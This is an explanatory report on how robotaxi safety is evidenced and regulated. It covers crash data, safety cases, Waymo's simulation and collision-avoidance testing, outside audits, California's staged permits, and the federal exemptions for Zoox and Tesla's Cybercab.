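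Tesla has not treated its supervised miles as sufficient proof that it is ready for a large deployment. On the July 2026 earnings call, its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company still had software and operational "kinks" to sort out in a small, controlled fleet first, The Standard reported. Starting small is a sensible way to introduce driverless cars, and it is much closer to Waymo's method than Musk makes it sound.

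### Zoox

The federal data include 53 Zoox incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. Teoh and colleagues judged that a person would or might have reported 10 of them to the police. That share, 19%, is close to Waymo's 18%, which suggests that the two companies' reports cover a similar range of minor and serious events, but it doesn't show how often Zoox's vehicles crash.

The researchers classed none of Zoox's incidents as driverless, so the 53 reports mostly describe test drivers supervising the software. They also predate the paid service in Las Vegas. Outsiders can use California's mileage reports to calculate a crash rate for supervised testing there, but there are no equivalent national reports to cover Las Vegas.

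### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

Outsiders know even less about how safely the Chinese fleets drive in China, because the US reporting order applies only to crashes on US roads. The fleet sizes and city counts of Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide measure scale and don't show whether their cars crash too often.

Pony.ai's insurance costs are more informative. The company reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a human-driven taxi. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so a low price suggests that it expects few or small claims. However, the figure comes from Pony.ai, not the insurer, and a large customer may get a discount for reasons unrelated to safety.

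These fleets are large enough to produce good evidence. If each of Pony.ai's nearly 2,800 cars drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 150 million miles a year. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for American cities, human drivers would have about 30 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, enough to detect a large improvement within a year. To check for one, an outsider would need the mileage, a list of crashes collected under a published rule, and a human benchmark for the same Chinese cities.

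### Proposals for better data

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage nationally by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised miles, and in-car supervision from remote supervision. That would clear up most of the confusion over Tesla's totals.

They also want better crash reports:

- NHTSA should stop companies from redacting an entire description.
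- Each report should state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving immediately before impact.
- Remote driving and remote assistance should have separate, carefully defined categories.
- Damage and injuries should be recorded on standard scales, with injuries on the one that police already use.

Waymo told Claims Journal that it supports stronger reporting requirements and already meets them voluntarily. The rule is a good one, but Waymo also has an interest in supporting it, because it would change little for Waymo and make its competitors disclose more.

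The main objection to publishing more data is confidentiality. Monthly mileage for each city would show competitors where a company is expanding and how heavily it uses its cars, and a detailed crash description might reveal how its software makes decisions. Even Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. But regulators could release city totals a few months late, when they would be of little use to competitors. Crash descriptions are a harder case, because the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones that explain the crash. NHTSA could let companies withhold software details but require them to publish what each vehicle did, how fast it was going and who was in control. A bystander could have seen most of this, so it is hard to defend as a trade secret.

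## Safety cases and the operator's decision to remove the driver

An operator about to send out its first car without a driver has no driverless crash record, and its record from supervised testing partly reflects what the test drivers did. It has to use simulation, track tests and engineering analysis to predict how the car will behave on its own. Operators increasingly present that prediction in a safety case, and California's 2026 regulations require one.

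### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system, such as that the car stops for red lights. The evidence is the test results, analyses or records that bear on the claim, and the argument is the set of reasons why that evidence is enough to believe it. Other industries adopted safety cases long before robotaxi companies did, often after a disaster. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a paper written for Waymo by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), cites the inquiry into the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

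Take the claim that a robotaxi handles stopped school buses safely, which Waymo's cars have not always done. American states generally require traffic to stop while a bus flashes its red lights and children get on or off. An operator could split the claim into four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the car recognises the bus, its red lights and its stop arm | Miss rates on recorded buses, by distance, weather and light | Low sun washes out the lights, or a district uses an unusual design |
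| **Prediction:** the car expects children to step out from behind the bus | Predicted paths compared with real ones at recorded stops | The recordings contain few children running late |
| **Response:** the car stops in time and stays stopped | Rules drawn from each state's law, then simulated and track tests | Engineers misread a law, or the car treats the bus as a double-parked truck and goes round it |
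| **Fallback:** when unsure, the car waits and asks for remote assistance | Tests with faulty sensors, and drills with remote staff | The car is wrong but not unsure, or the assistant misreads the picture |

If the car handles 300 varied test scenes without a mistake, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the zero-event rule used earlier for deaths. At that limit, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped school buses a day could still pass ten of them illegally. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 scenes without a mistake, far too many to stage on a track. This is the main reason operators rely heavily on simulation.

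The four claims also depend on each other. For example, the car requests help from remote staff only when its confidence is low. Suppose it misses one stopped bus in 1,000 and remote staff catch nine mistakes in ten. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one illegal pass in 10,000. But if the car misses those buses because it classifies them as parked trucks with high confidence, it sends no requests, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. An argument that treats remote staff as an independent layer of protection would be wrong by a factor of ten, even with accurate test results.

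### UL 4600

The main standard for these documents is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published in April 2020. Philip Koopman, who objects to judging safety by total deaths, led its development. The standard is 281 pages long and concerns the quality of the safety argument rather than the design of the car, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Much of it is long lists of things a company should consider, from risk analysis and data integrity to how the vehicle deals with people who are not driving it. Companies can still use older standards, such as ISO 26262 for failures in vehicle electronics. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over them.

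UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and that it does not govern the ethics of releasing a product. An assessor could use the standard to ask whether the operator had considered low sun shining on a school bus's lights, but not to decide whether missing one bus in 1,000 is acceptable. In principle, two companies could both conform even if one accepted ten times the risk of the other.

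UL 4600 sets no numerical safety target. That was reasonable in 2020, when no company had enough driverless miles to show what was achievable. Conforming to the standard is therefore evidence of careful work, but not of a particular level of safety.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo described its safety methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a new combination of software, hardware and service area.

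The work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong in the equipment, the driving and the running of the service, then estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do. They have to reduce any risk above a set target. They also write requirements for the system and attach a test to each one. A separate criterion covers cyberattacks.

Other criteria concern how the car drives. Waymo tests how it responds to emergencies in simulation and on closed courses, checks that it complies with traffic law, and looks separately at pedestrians, cyclists and the most dangerous kinds of crash. One criterion covers improper stops and strandings, which matter to a city even if nobody is hurt.

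Waymo also predicts a crash rate and compares it with a human benchmark. The prediction includes simulated collisions, which engineers find by modeling what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles driven in 2019, and 29 of them occurred only in simulation.

The owner of each method then reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board makes the decision.

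The board can also limit a release by excluding dense fog, starting with a few cars, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing more miles in some cities than in others. A mileage cap does not make any single trip safer, but a fleet limited to 1 million miles should have a tenth as many crashes as one that drives 10 million at the same crash rate. The company can compare early results with its prediction before it raises the cap.

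No formula turns the twelve results into a decision. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion formally outranks the others, and that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is fair, since it is hard to see how to add a software vulnerability to a rate of blocked lanes. But they do not publish the targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether a release met all of them or whether the board approved it after it had missed one.

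Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, organises its safety case differently from Waymo. Aurora (2021) published a framework meant for both trucks and passenger cars, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses headings such as driving proficiently, failing safely, improving continuously and operating with resilience. A reader could look for evidence on camera failure under "failing safely", whereas Waymo's might be spread over several test methods. Aurora's arrangement makes its claims easier to see, though Waymo's shows more clearly how the company tests. Aurora also decides for itself when a case is complete, and its *Guiding the industry* reports that it has done so for several releases.

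### The collision-avoidance tests

Waymo has described its emergency tests in unusual detail. In each test, another road user does something surprising and the software has to respond. Waymo compares the response with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), its computer model of an attentive driver.

The model's reaction time comes from recordings of real drivers and depends on how quickly the danger develops. Waymo then runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A person would have to choose one without knowing the outcome, so the model is a demanding benchmark. Waymo shortens the model's reaction time in tests with pedestrians and cyclists.

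*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. About 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involved another vehicle. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, both at avoiding collisions and at avoiding those likely to injure someone seriously. "Likely" meant an estimated 10% chance of serious injury for an adult pedestrian and 1.5% for a child.

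The software passed, but the paper does not give the software's scores. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives results for a much smaller set, 16 conflicts from the reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes, and the attentive-driver model prevented 10. The software reduced serious-injury risk by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

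A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The injury result is more persuasive because the software did better in every case. Both drivers approached each conflict in the same way, at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. If the software's main advantage is slowing down earlier, this test would not show it.

Deciding whether a release passes still involves judgement. In one group of pedestrian tests, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Kusano and colleagues found that the new software braked early and hard where the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo decided that the new behaviour was more cautious and made no further changes, since the results for that group of tests still met the target. The explanation is plausible, but a company can interpret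 a worse score as an improvement, so it matters who reviews the decision.

These tests don't cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts, or sensor failures. They would not have revealed that a car might drive into a construction closure or a flooded lane, because no other road user does anything surprising there. Waymo relies on its other criteria to catch such faults.

### Simulation as evidence

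By early 2023 Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. The simplest kind of simulation feeds recorded sensor data to new software to see what it would do. Engineers can also change a recording, for example by making another car arrive half a second sooner. For situations too dangerous to stage, they generate the whole scene, including the noise in the sensor readings.

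Before each new driverless launch, Waymo tests the simulator itself by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track, with the same software and soft dummies in place of people. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track. This is a useful check on whether the simulator understates the car's collisions, but it works only with targets that a car can safely hit. Those are mostly dummy pedestrians and cyclists, whereas about half of the 13,000 scenarios involve other vehicles.

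The harder problem is a situation that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. Its scenario library had no match for 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the review shows that after years of testing, its engineers still had not foreseen a quarter of these events, even though some involved common maneuvers.

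A situation that is familiar for one car can also be new for a fleet. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was "a novel challenge" and that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area. A simulation of one car at one dark signal cannot show whether remote staff could keep up if hundreds of cars asked for help on the same evening.

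Simulated road users are another weak point. If the software brakes earlier than the car did in a recording, the recorded driver behind it will not react. Engineers can replace that driver with a model, but the model may not behave like a person. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests leave out what happens to other traffic after the car's emergency manoeuvre, because that would require guessing how other drivers would respond.

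A test that ends once the first collision has been avoided can record a success and miss a crash that follows. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulation in which traffic interacted with Autoware, an open-source driving system. A car cut in, Autoware braked to a halt, and the other car drove away. Autoware then set off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

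Simulated crash rates need the most caution. A car that fails 100 of 10,000 preset scenes is extremely dangerous if it meets scenes like those 100 once every 1,000 miles, but it may be safer than a human driver if it meets them once every 10 million miles. Converting the 1% failure rate into crashes per mile therefore requires knowing how common each scene is. Waymo does not assign such frequencies to its collision-avoidance scenarios and does not use them to estimate a crash rate.

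TeraSim is designed to solve this by reproducing how often each behaviour occurs in real traffic. Because crashes would then be very rare, it makes dangerous behaviour more common and corrects for that afterwards. If drivers in the simulator run red lights 1,000 times as often as real drivers, each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction is sound if the assumed real-world frequency is right. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the designers assumed, the simulator will count only half as many of these crashes as it should.

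Using this method, Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. They gave it perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the estimate excludes perception errors. They also did not check the estimate against Autoware's crash rate on real roads. Despite these limitations, the gap is large enough to be strong evidence that the software was not ready, but a simulated crash rate 20% below the human one would be weak evidence that a car was ready.

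Waymo can make that check because it monitors each release and compares the results with its predictions. Publishing past predictions alongside the crash rates that followed would show how far to trust the next one. This would reveal few trade secrets, but companies in the industry commonly keep their methods secret. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies of rare driving situations and noted that much of the leading companies' methodology remains undisclosed.

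### Who checks the case

The company that wants to remove the driver also writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and decides whether it is enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that a system is safe and stop when they find it. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation start with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, which would leave this problem in place.

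Waymo has tried to limit bias in its safety case, which is a set of tables in ordinary language with columns for the limits of each argument and the alternatives rejected. The people who write the case did not develop the test methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Favarò and colleagues also concede that a well-made argument does not mean the automated driving system is good. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and the company has published its method rather than the case itself.

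The industry has responded mainly with outside audits. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that the policies were followed. They found that the process met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases, and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. For remote assistance, they examined training and practice during a site visit of several days and found that Waymo followed AVSC guidance there too. Waymo (2024) had earlier reported a TÜV SÜD review of its work with police and fire crews.

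Aurora's audit examined the safety case itself more closely. In June 2026 Edge Case, the Pittsburgh firm where Koopman worked when he led the writing of UL 4600, announced that its three-month review had found Aurora's safety case well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. An earlier audit, in 2024, covered Aurora's safety organisation and culture and included an interview with the chief executive, according to Business Wire. Another trucking company, Torc, says an outside assessor checks its arguments and the quality of its evidence, but does not name the assessor.

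These audits are useful because an outsider who interviews staff can find out whether a company follows its written procedures, which crash statistics cannot show. But TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo produces and manages its safety case, and did not announce any finding on whether the cars were safe enough to drive alone. The AVSC guidance does not set a required level of safety for this either. Waymo also says it has spent years helping to shape the industry practices that auditors now measure it against.

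The remote assistance audit shows how much an audit's scope matters. About a month after Waymo announced the favourable result, its cars were stopping at intersections during the San Francisco power cut. The auditors were not necessarily wrong, because a programme can follow good practice on training and still lack the staff for a sudden surge of requests. An audit that included a drill with several hundred simultaneous requests would have tested whether there were enough staff.

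Listed companies normally pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work under public rules about what they must examine and disclose, and investors can read the accounts. In a comparable audit of a safety case, the auditor could choose some of the test scenes, see the failed tests and the targets, and publish any disagreement with the company. None of the audits that Waymo or Aurora has announced is described as working this way.

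## Staged permits in California

Waymo and Aurora chose their own auditors, but in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also reviews the safety case and can refuse a permit. A company needs separate DMV permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment, which includes commercial service. It then needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers.

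The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. The previous rules on driverless cars, from 2018, set no minimum mileage and did not make companies go through the stages in order, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing.

### Testing with a driver

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the first two stages. For the first, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, list each car and its software version, and describe how it trains its test drivers. It must already have tested the cars in controlled conditions that imitate the roads it plans to use, and have decided for itself that public testing is reasonably safe. The $3,600 fee covers up to 10 cars and 20 test drivers.

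Since April 2026 the company must also describe its safety case, which has to address 14 areas. Ten apply at every stage:

- the planned use, including the expected fleet size
- system design
- changes to the base vehicle
- testing
- how people interact with the system
- safety management
- fleet maintenance
- incident response
- what happens after a crash
- cybersecurity

The other four apply only when the company plans to remove the driver. They cover the ODD, remote operations, dealings with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers. For remote assistance, the company must give the average and maximum delay on the link to the car and explain how it tested that the service can cope with those delays.

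The DMV checks within 10 business days that all the documents are there, then reviews their content. It must approve an application that is "sufficient" and meets all the requirements, but Covington points out that the DMV decides what is sufficient. The DMV may bring in outside experts. It asks applicants only to describe how the evidence supports the safety case because, it says, the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer who never asks for more than that description could approve an application that describes weak tests well.

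In June 2026, 36 companies had this permit, down from a peak of 58.

### Driverless testing

To apply for the second permit, a company must have driven at least 50,000 automated miles with a test driver, spread throughout the ODD. It reports those miles along with the past year's system failures, crashes and hard braking. It also certifies that the cars are Level 4 or 5 and are designed to obey traffic law except where safety requires otherwise, and that it continuously monitors its link to them.

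Much of the application concerns emergencies. The company has to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and tell its cars to leave or avoid an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. It must also give police and fire crews a plan for approaching, disabling and moving a car. The company gives local authorities written notice of the roads, times and number of vehicles, but does not need their consent.

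The DMV again decides whether the application is sufficient. Members of the public may ride during either testing stage, but only for free. Six companies had received a driverless testing permit by June 2026.

### Deployment

For a driverless service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles, this time without a driver. The company must also submit its safety case again, report any time a car became immobilised in the past year, and certify that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe.

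The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This standard, which is undefined, replaced the requirement that the vehicles be "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording also covers "exacerbating injury", so the DMV can consider whether a car worsened a patient's injuries by blocking an ambulance.

The DMV must give 30 days' public notice before approving a driverless service. A company it turns down can request a hearing, but the director or another DMV official conducts it.

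### What 50,000 miles can show

Fifty thousand miles is far too short to measure a fleet's injury crash rate. The human benchmark for Waymo's cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 over that distance. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have an 83% chance of finishing without an injury crash, and a fleet with ten times the human rate would still have a 15% chance.

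Under the zero-event rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows with 95% confidence only that a fleet's injury-crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, sixteen times the human benchmark. This limit applies only to the driverless stage, because test drivers prevent some crashes in the first stage. Showing with the same confidence that a fleet matches the national rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million injury-free miles, 78 times as many.

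The 50,000-mile minimum is more useful for finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 miles should appear about ten times during testing. One that occurs once every 50,000 miles has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and that chance rises to 90% for a fault that occurs once every 500,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would encounter the rarest of these faults about every five days.

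Rare conditions get even less testing. If 1% of a company's driving is in fog, only about 500 of 50,000 miles will be foggy. The rule for heavy trucks requires 500,000 miles at each stage "in all conditions" for which the company designed the system, but the rule for light vehicles lacks those words.

The rule also doesn't limit how many failures a company may have during its 50,000 miles, so the DMV has to judge whether the results are good enough. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day could finish in 50 days, and Waymo's national fleet covers that distance in about two hours. The minimum usefully stops a company from skipping supervised testing, but completing it is very little evidence that a car is ready to drive alone.

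### Changes that need new permission

A company needs the DMV's approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- removing a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each change normally requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. New software is not on the list of changes that require an application, so a company can rewrite the software that decides when to brake without applying, even though it would have to apply to add Sundays to a weekday-only permit. The DMV can suspend a company for deploying undisclosed functions, but it isn't clear that better or worse braking would count as a new function.

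Leaving routine updates out makes sense because waiting for approval would delay repairs to known faults. But the DMV also dropped a proposal that companies report material changes to their safety cases within 10 business days, after commenters said the meaning of "material" was unclear. Deployment permits, unlike two-year testing permits, have no expiry date. A company that keeps the same vehicles, places and hours could therefore run new software for years without updating the safety case it gave the DMV, unless the DMV asked for a new one.

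### Permission to carry passengers

The CPUC began two pilot programmes in 2018, one with a driver and one without, in which rides must be free, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. In November 2020 it added two deployment programmes that allow fares. Each programme requires the corresponding DMV permit first.

For driverless rides, the company must also submit a passenger safety plan. It then files quarterly reports, which Smart Cities Dive says include pick-up and drop-off locations, mileage and the availability of wheelchair-accessible rides. The DMV permit covers the driving, so the CPUC does not have to repeat the DMV's review of the software.

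Waymo needed nine years to get from its first test permit to paid driverless rides:

| Date | Agency | What Waymo could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DMV | Test with a driver |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test without a driver |
| July 2019 | CPUC | Give free rides with a test driver |
| 28 February 2022 | CPUC | Charge fares with a test driver |
| 18 November 2022 | CPUC | Give free driverless rides |
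| 10 August 2023 | CPUC | Charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco |

The 2018 date comes from *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018), and the 2019 date comes from Hawkins's *Waymo self driving cars passengers permit california pick up*. The CPUC itself announced the later permissions, including permission for the first paid rides (CPUC, 2022).

Waymo had driven more than 13 million test miles by August 2023, according to CBT News. That is more than 130 times the 100,000 miles that the two testing stages now require. From 2023 to September 2025, it drove 61.5 million miles in California, 32.3 million of them with passengers. It carried the public on freeways from November 2025 until the DMV barred it from them a year later.

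### The August 2023 vote

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted to let both Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless services in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transportation authority had asked it in January to reject Waymo's request. In a letter, the authority cited 911 calls about erratic driving and about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for several minutes to hours. Many of these stops were on downtown streets, bus routes and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. The authority thought most stops went unreported because they happened late at night.

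The city's fears about emergency vehicles soon proved justified, at least for Cruise. Within days of the vote, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October after a more serious crash.

By June 2026, Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than the human benchmark, which makes the CPUC's vote look much better in its case. But the CPUC gave Waymo and Cruise the same permission on the same day, and Cruise lost its permits within three months. Three stages of DMV permits had not distinguished between the two companies.

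Part of the problem was that the DMV knew about immobilised cars only from social media and news reports, so it had no reliable count for comparing the two companies. It now collects those counts instead of the old disengagement reports.

### Restrictions and police notices

After the incidents in August 2023, the DMV could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits but could not order anything less, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order such a cut. It can also restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive, limit their speed, or require a test driver on board, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

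The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days before it suspends or restricts a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is substantially likely to suffer severe injury or worse before the DMV can finish investigating. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

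These smaller measures make it easier for the DMV to act. By June 2026 it had taken formal action against only two companies, perhaps partly because suspending a whole service is a drastic step. Its freeway order against Waymo that November let the company's cars keep running on other streets.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with it. It could still alert the DMV to dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

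### Tesla's permits

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed Tesla among the companies permitted to test with a driver, but Tesla has not reached the driverless stages. It had logged no test miles in the state for six years in a row, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. In August 2026, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, which covers two kinds of pilot permit and two kinds of deployment permit, did not list Tesla. Waymo held all four kinds, while Zoox held only the two pilot permits and so could not charge fares.

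Tesla can charge for rides in the San Francisco Bay Area because a human drives each car with the help of its supervised software. California treats this as ordinary driving, so the miles don't count towards a driverless permit. If Tesla registered the same trips as Level 4 tests, the miles would count, but it would have to stop charging passengers and start reporting system failures.

Tesla's driverless miles in Texas and Florida don't count toward a California permit either. The DMV lets truck makers count some testing done in other states, but it doesn't allow this for light vehicles.

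Tesla hasn't applied for permission to run a robotaxi service in California, so the state can't be blamed for refusing it. Elon Musk often describes California's regulations as the main obstacle to the service, according to Fine Day Radio's *Tesla Fails to Take Steps for California Self-Driving Cars Despite Musk's Claims*. The permits do take longer to get than permission in Texas, but a company with Tesla's resources could drive the first 50,000 miles within weeks.

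### Objections and the DMV's answers

Tesla opposed the minimum mileages and what it called "overly burdensome reporting requirements". Other commenters complained that the safety-case rule went further than the definition in UL 4600. The DMV kept the minimum mileages and the safety case but removed some of the paperwork. For instance, it dropped individual permits for remote assistants and no longer asks permit applicants to explain every hard-braking event in writing. These concessions seem reasonable because the DMV can still demand details about any incident that worries it.

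Companies also worried that outside experts would see their trade secrets. The DMV replied that contracts would bind the experts to secrecy and that exemptions in public-records law would protect confidential material. It added that the Legislature had encouraged it to consult experts. The confidentiality protections answer the companies' concern, but they also mean the public may never see the documents the DMV relies on to grant a permit.

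The objection about federal law is harder to resolve. California requires a two-way voice device for emergency crews and a cabin indicator, such as a light, that shows when the system is driving. Covington notes that such requirements may encroach on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design, in which case federal law could override them. The DMV reduced another overlap with federal rules by accepting crash reports in the federal format. It had less freedom over the voice device because a 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires it.

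The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued in August 2026 to have the new rules repealed. The union has long campaigned for a human driver on board automated heavy trucks. Days after the suit, the DMV issued the first permits to test such trucks to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The DMV requires ten times as many test miles for these trucks as for cars and largely keeps them off streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods and school zones. These conditions address some safety concerns but not the threat to drivers' jobs. If the court struck down all the new rules, not just those for trucks, the DMV could also lose its new power to restrict robotaxis.

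Cities wanted more control over robotaxis on their streets, but a 2024 bill that would have let each local government regulate them failed. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* argued that different rules in each city could have seriously hampered the industry. AB 1777 instead gave local emergency officials the power to order robotaxis out of an area for the duration of an incident, such as a fire. Only the DMV can restrict them on a street where they block traffic every week.

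## Approval under US federal law, in other states and abroad

US federal law does not require a company to show how well its software drives. California requires test miles and a safety case before the company removes the driver, while Texas and Arizona accept signed statements. Britain and the European Union require an official to examine the vehicle first.

### What the federal standards cover

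The federal standards cover only equipment. NHTSA acknowledged this when it allowed Zoox to charge fares in vehicles without driver's controls. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system (ADS) that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

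NHTSA can therefore ask whether a vehicle without a brake pedal stops as quickly as one with a pedal, but it has no standard for when the software should brake.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its carriage-style vehicle met the federal standards, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry, and the dispute lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption.

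On 4 August 2025, NHTSA allowed Zoox to run its vehicles as demonstrations but barred it from charging fares. When NHTSA closed its inquiry, it noted that Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles met all federal standards. Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption, and NHTSA took public comments until 10 April 2026. According to NHTSA, the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

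NHTSA lists eight standards that the exemption covers in part: those for defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. Of the four grounds for an exemption in federal law, Zoox relied on the one that requires the whole vehicle to be at least as safe as one that meets every standard. This is a sensible test for equipment, because a car with no driver is no less safe without a rear-view mirror. The car still has to stop, so Zoox needed to show that its brakes worked as well as those of a car with a brake pedal.

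The exemption also places conditions on the driving. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where it operates.

The law firm Baker Donelson describes further conditions in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*:

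- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations every month.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA finds an imminent safety risk.

NHTSA began collecting Zoox's disengagement reports three months after California ended its own collection, which had covered all companies. NHTSA sets the limits on Zoox's service in documents called Operational Authorizations, which it can widen, tighten or suspend without reopening the exemption. A company could start in good weather and later ask for permission to drive in rain, once it had evidence that it could do so safely.

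These conditions give NHTSA closer oversight of Zoox, which had 105 vehicles in July, than of Waymo's much larger fleet. Waymo's cars need no exemption, so NHTSA has none to attach conditions to. Zoox's vehicles need one because they lack steering wheels, which is a strange reason to watch Zoox's software more closely than Waymo's.

NHTSA did not need a driverless crash rate to grant Zoox its exemption, and Zoox has not published one. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that NHTSA seemed to favour mass deployment although there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles were safe. Her criticism is fair for the Zoox decision but too sweeping for autonomous vehicles in general, given Waymo's record on injuries.

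### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab and told NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, and the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

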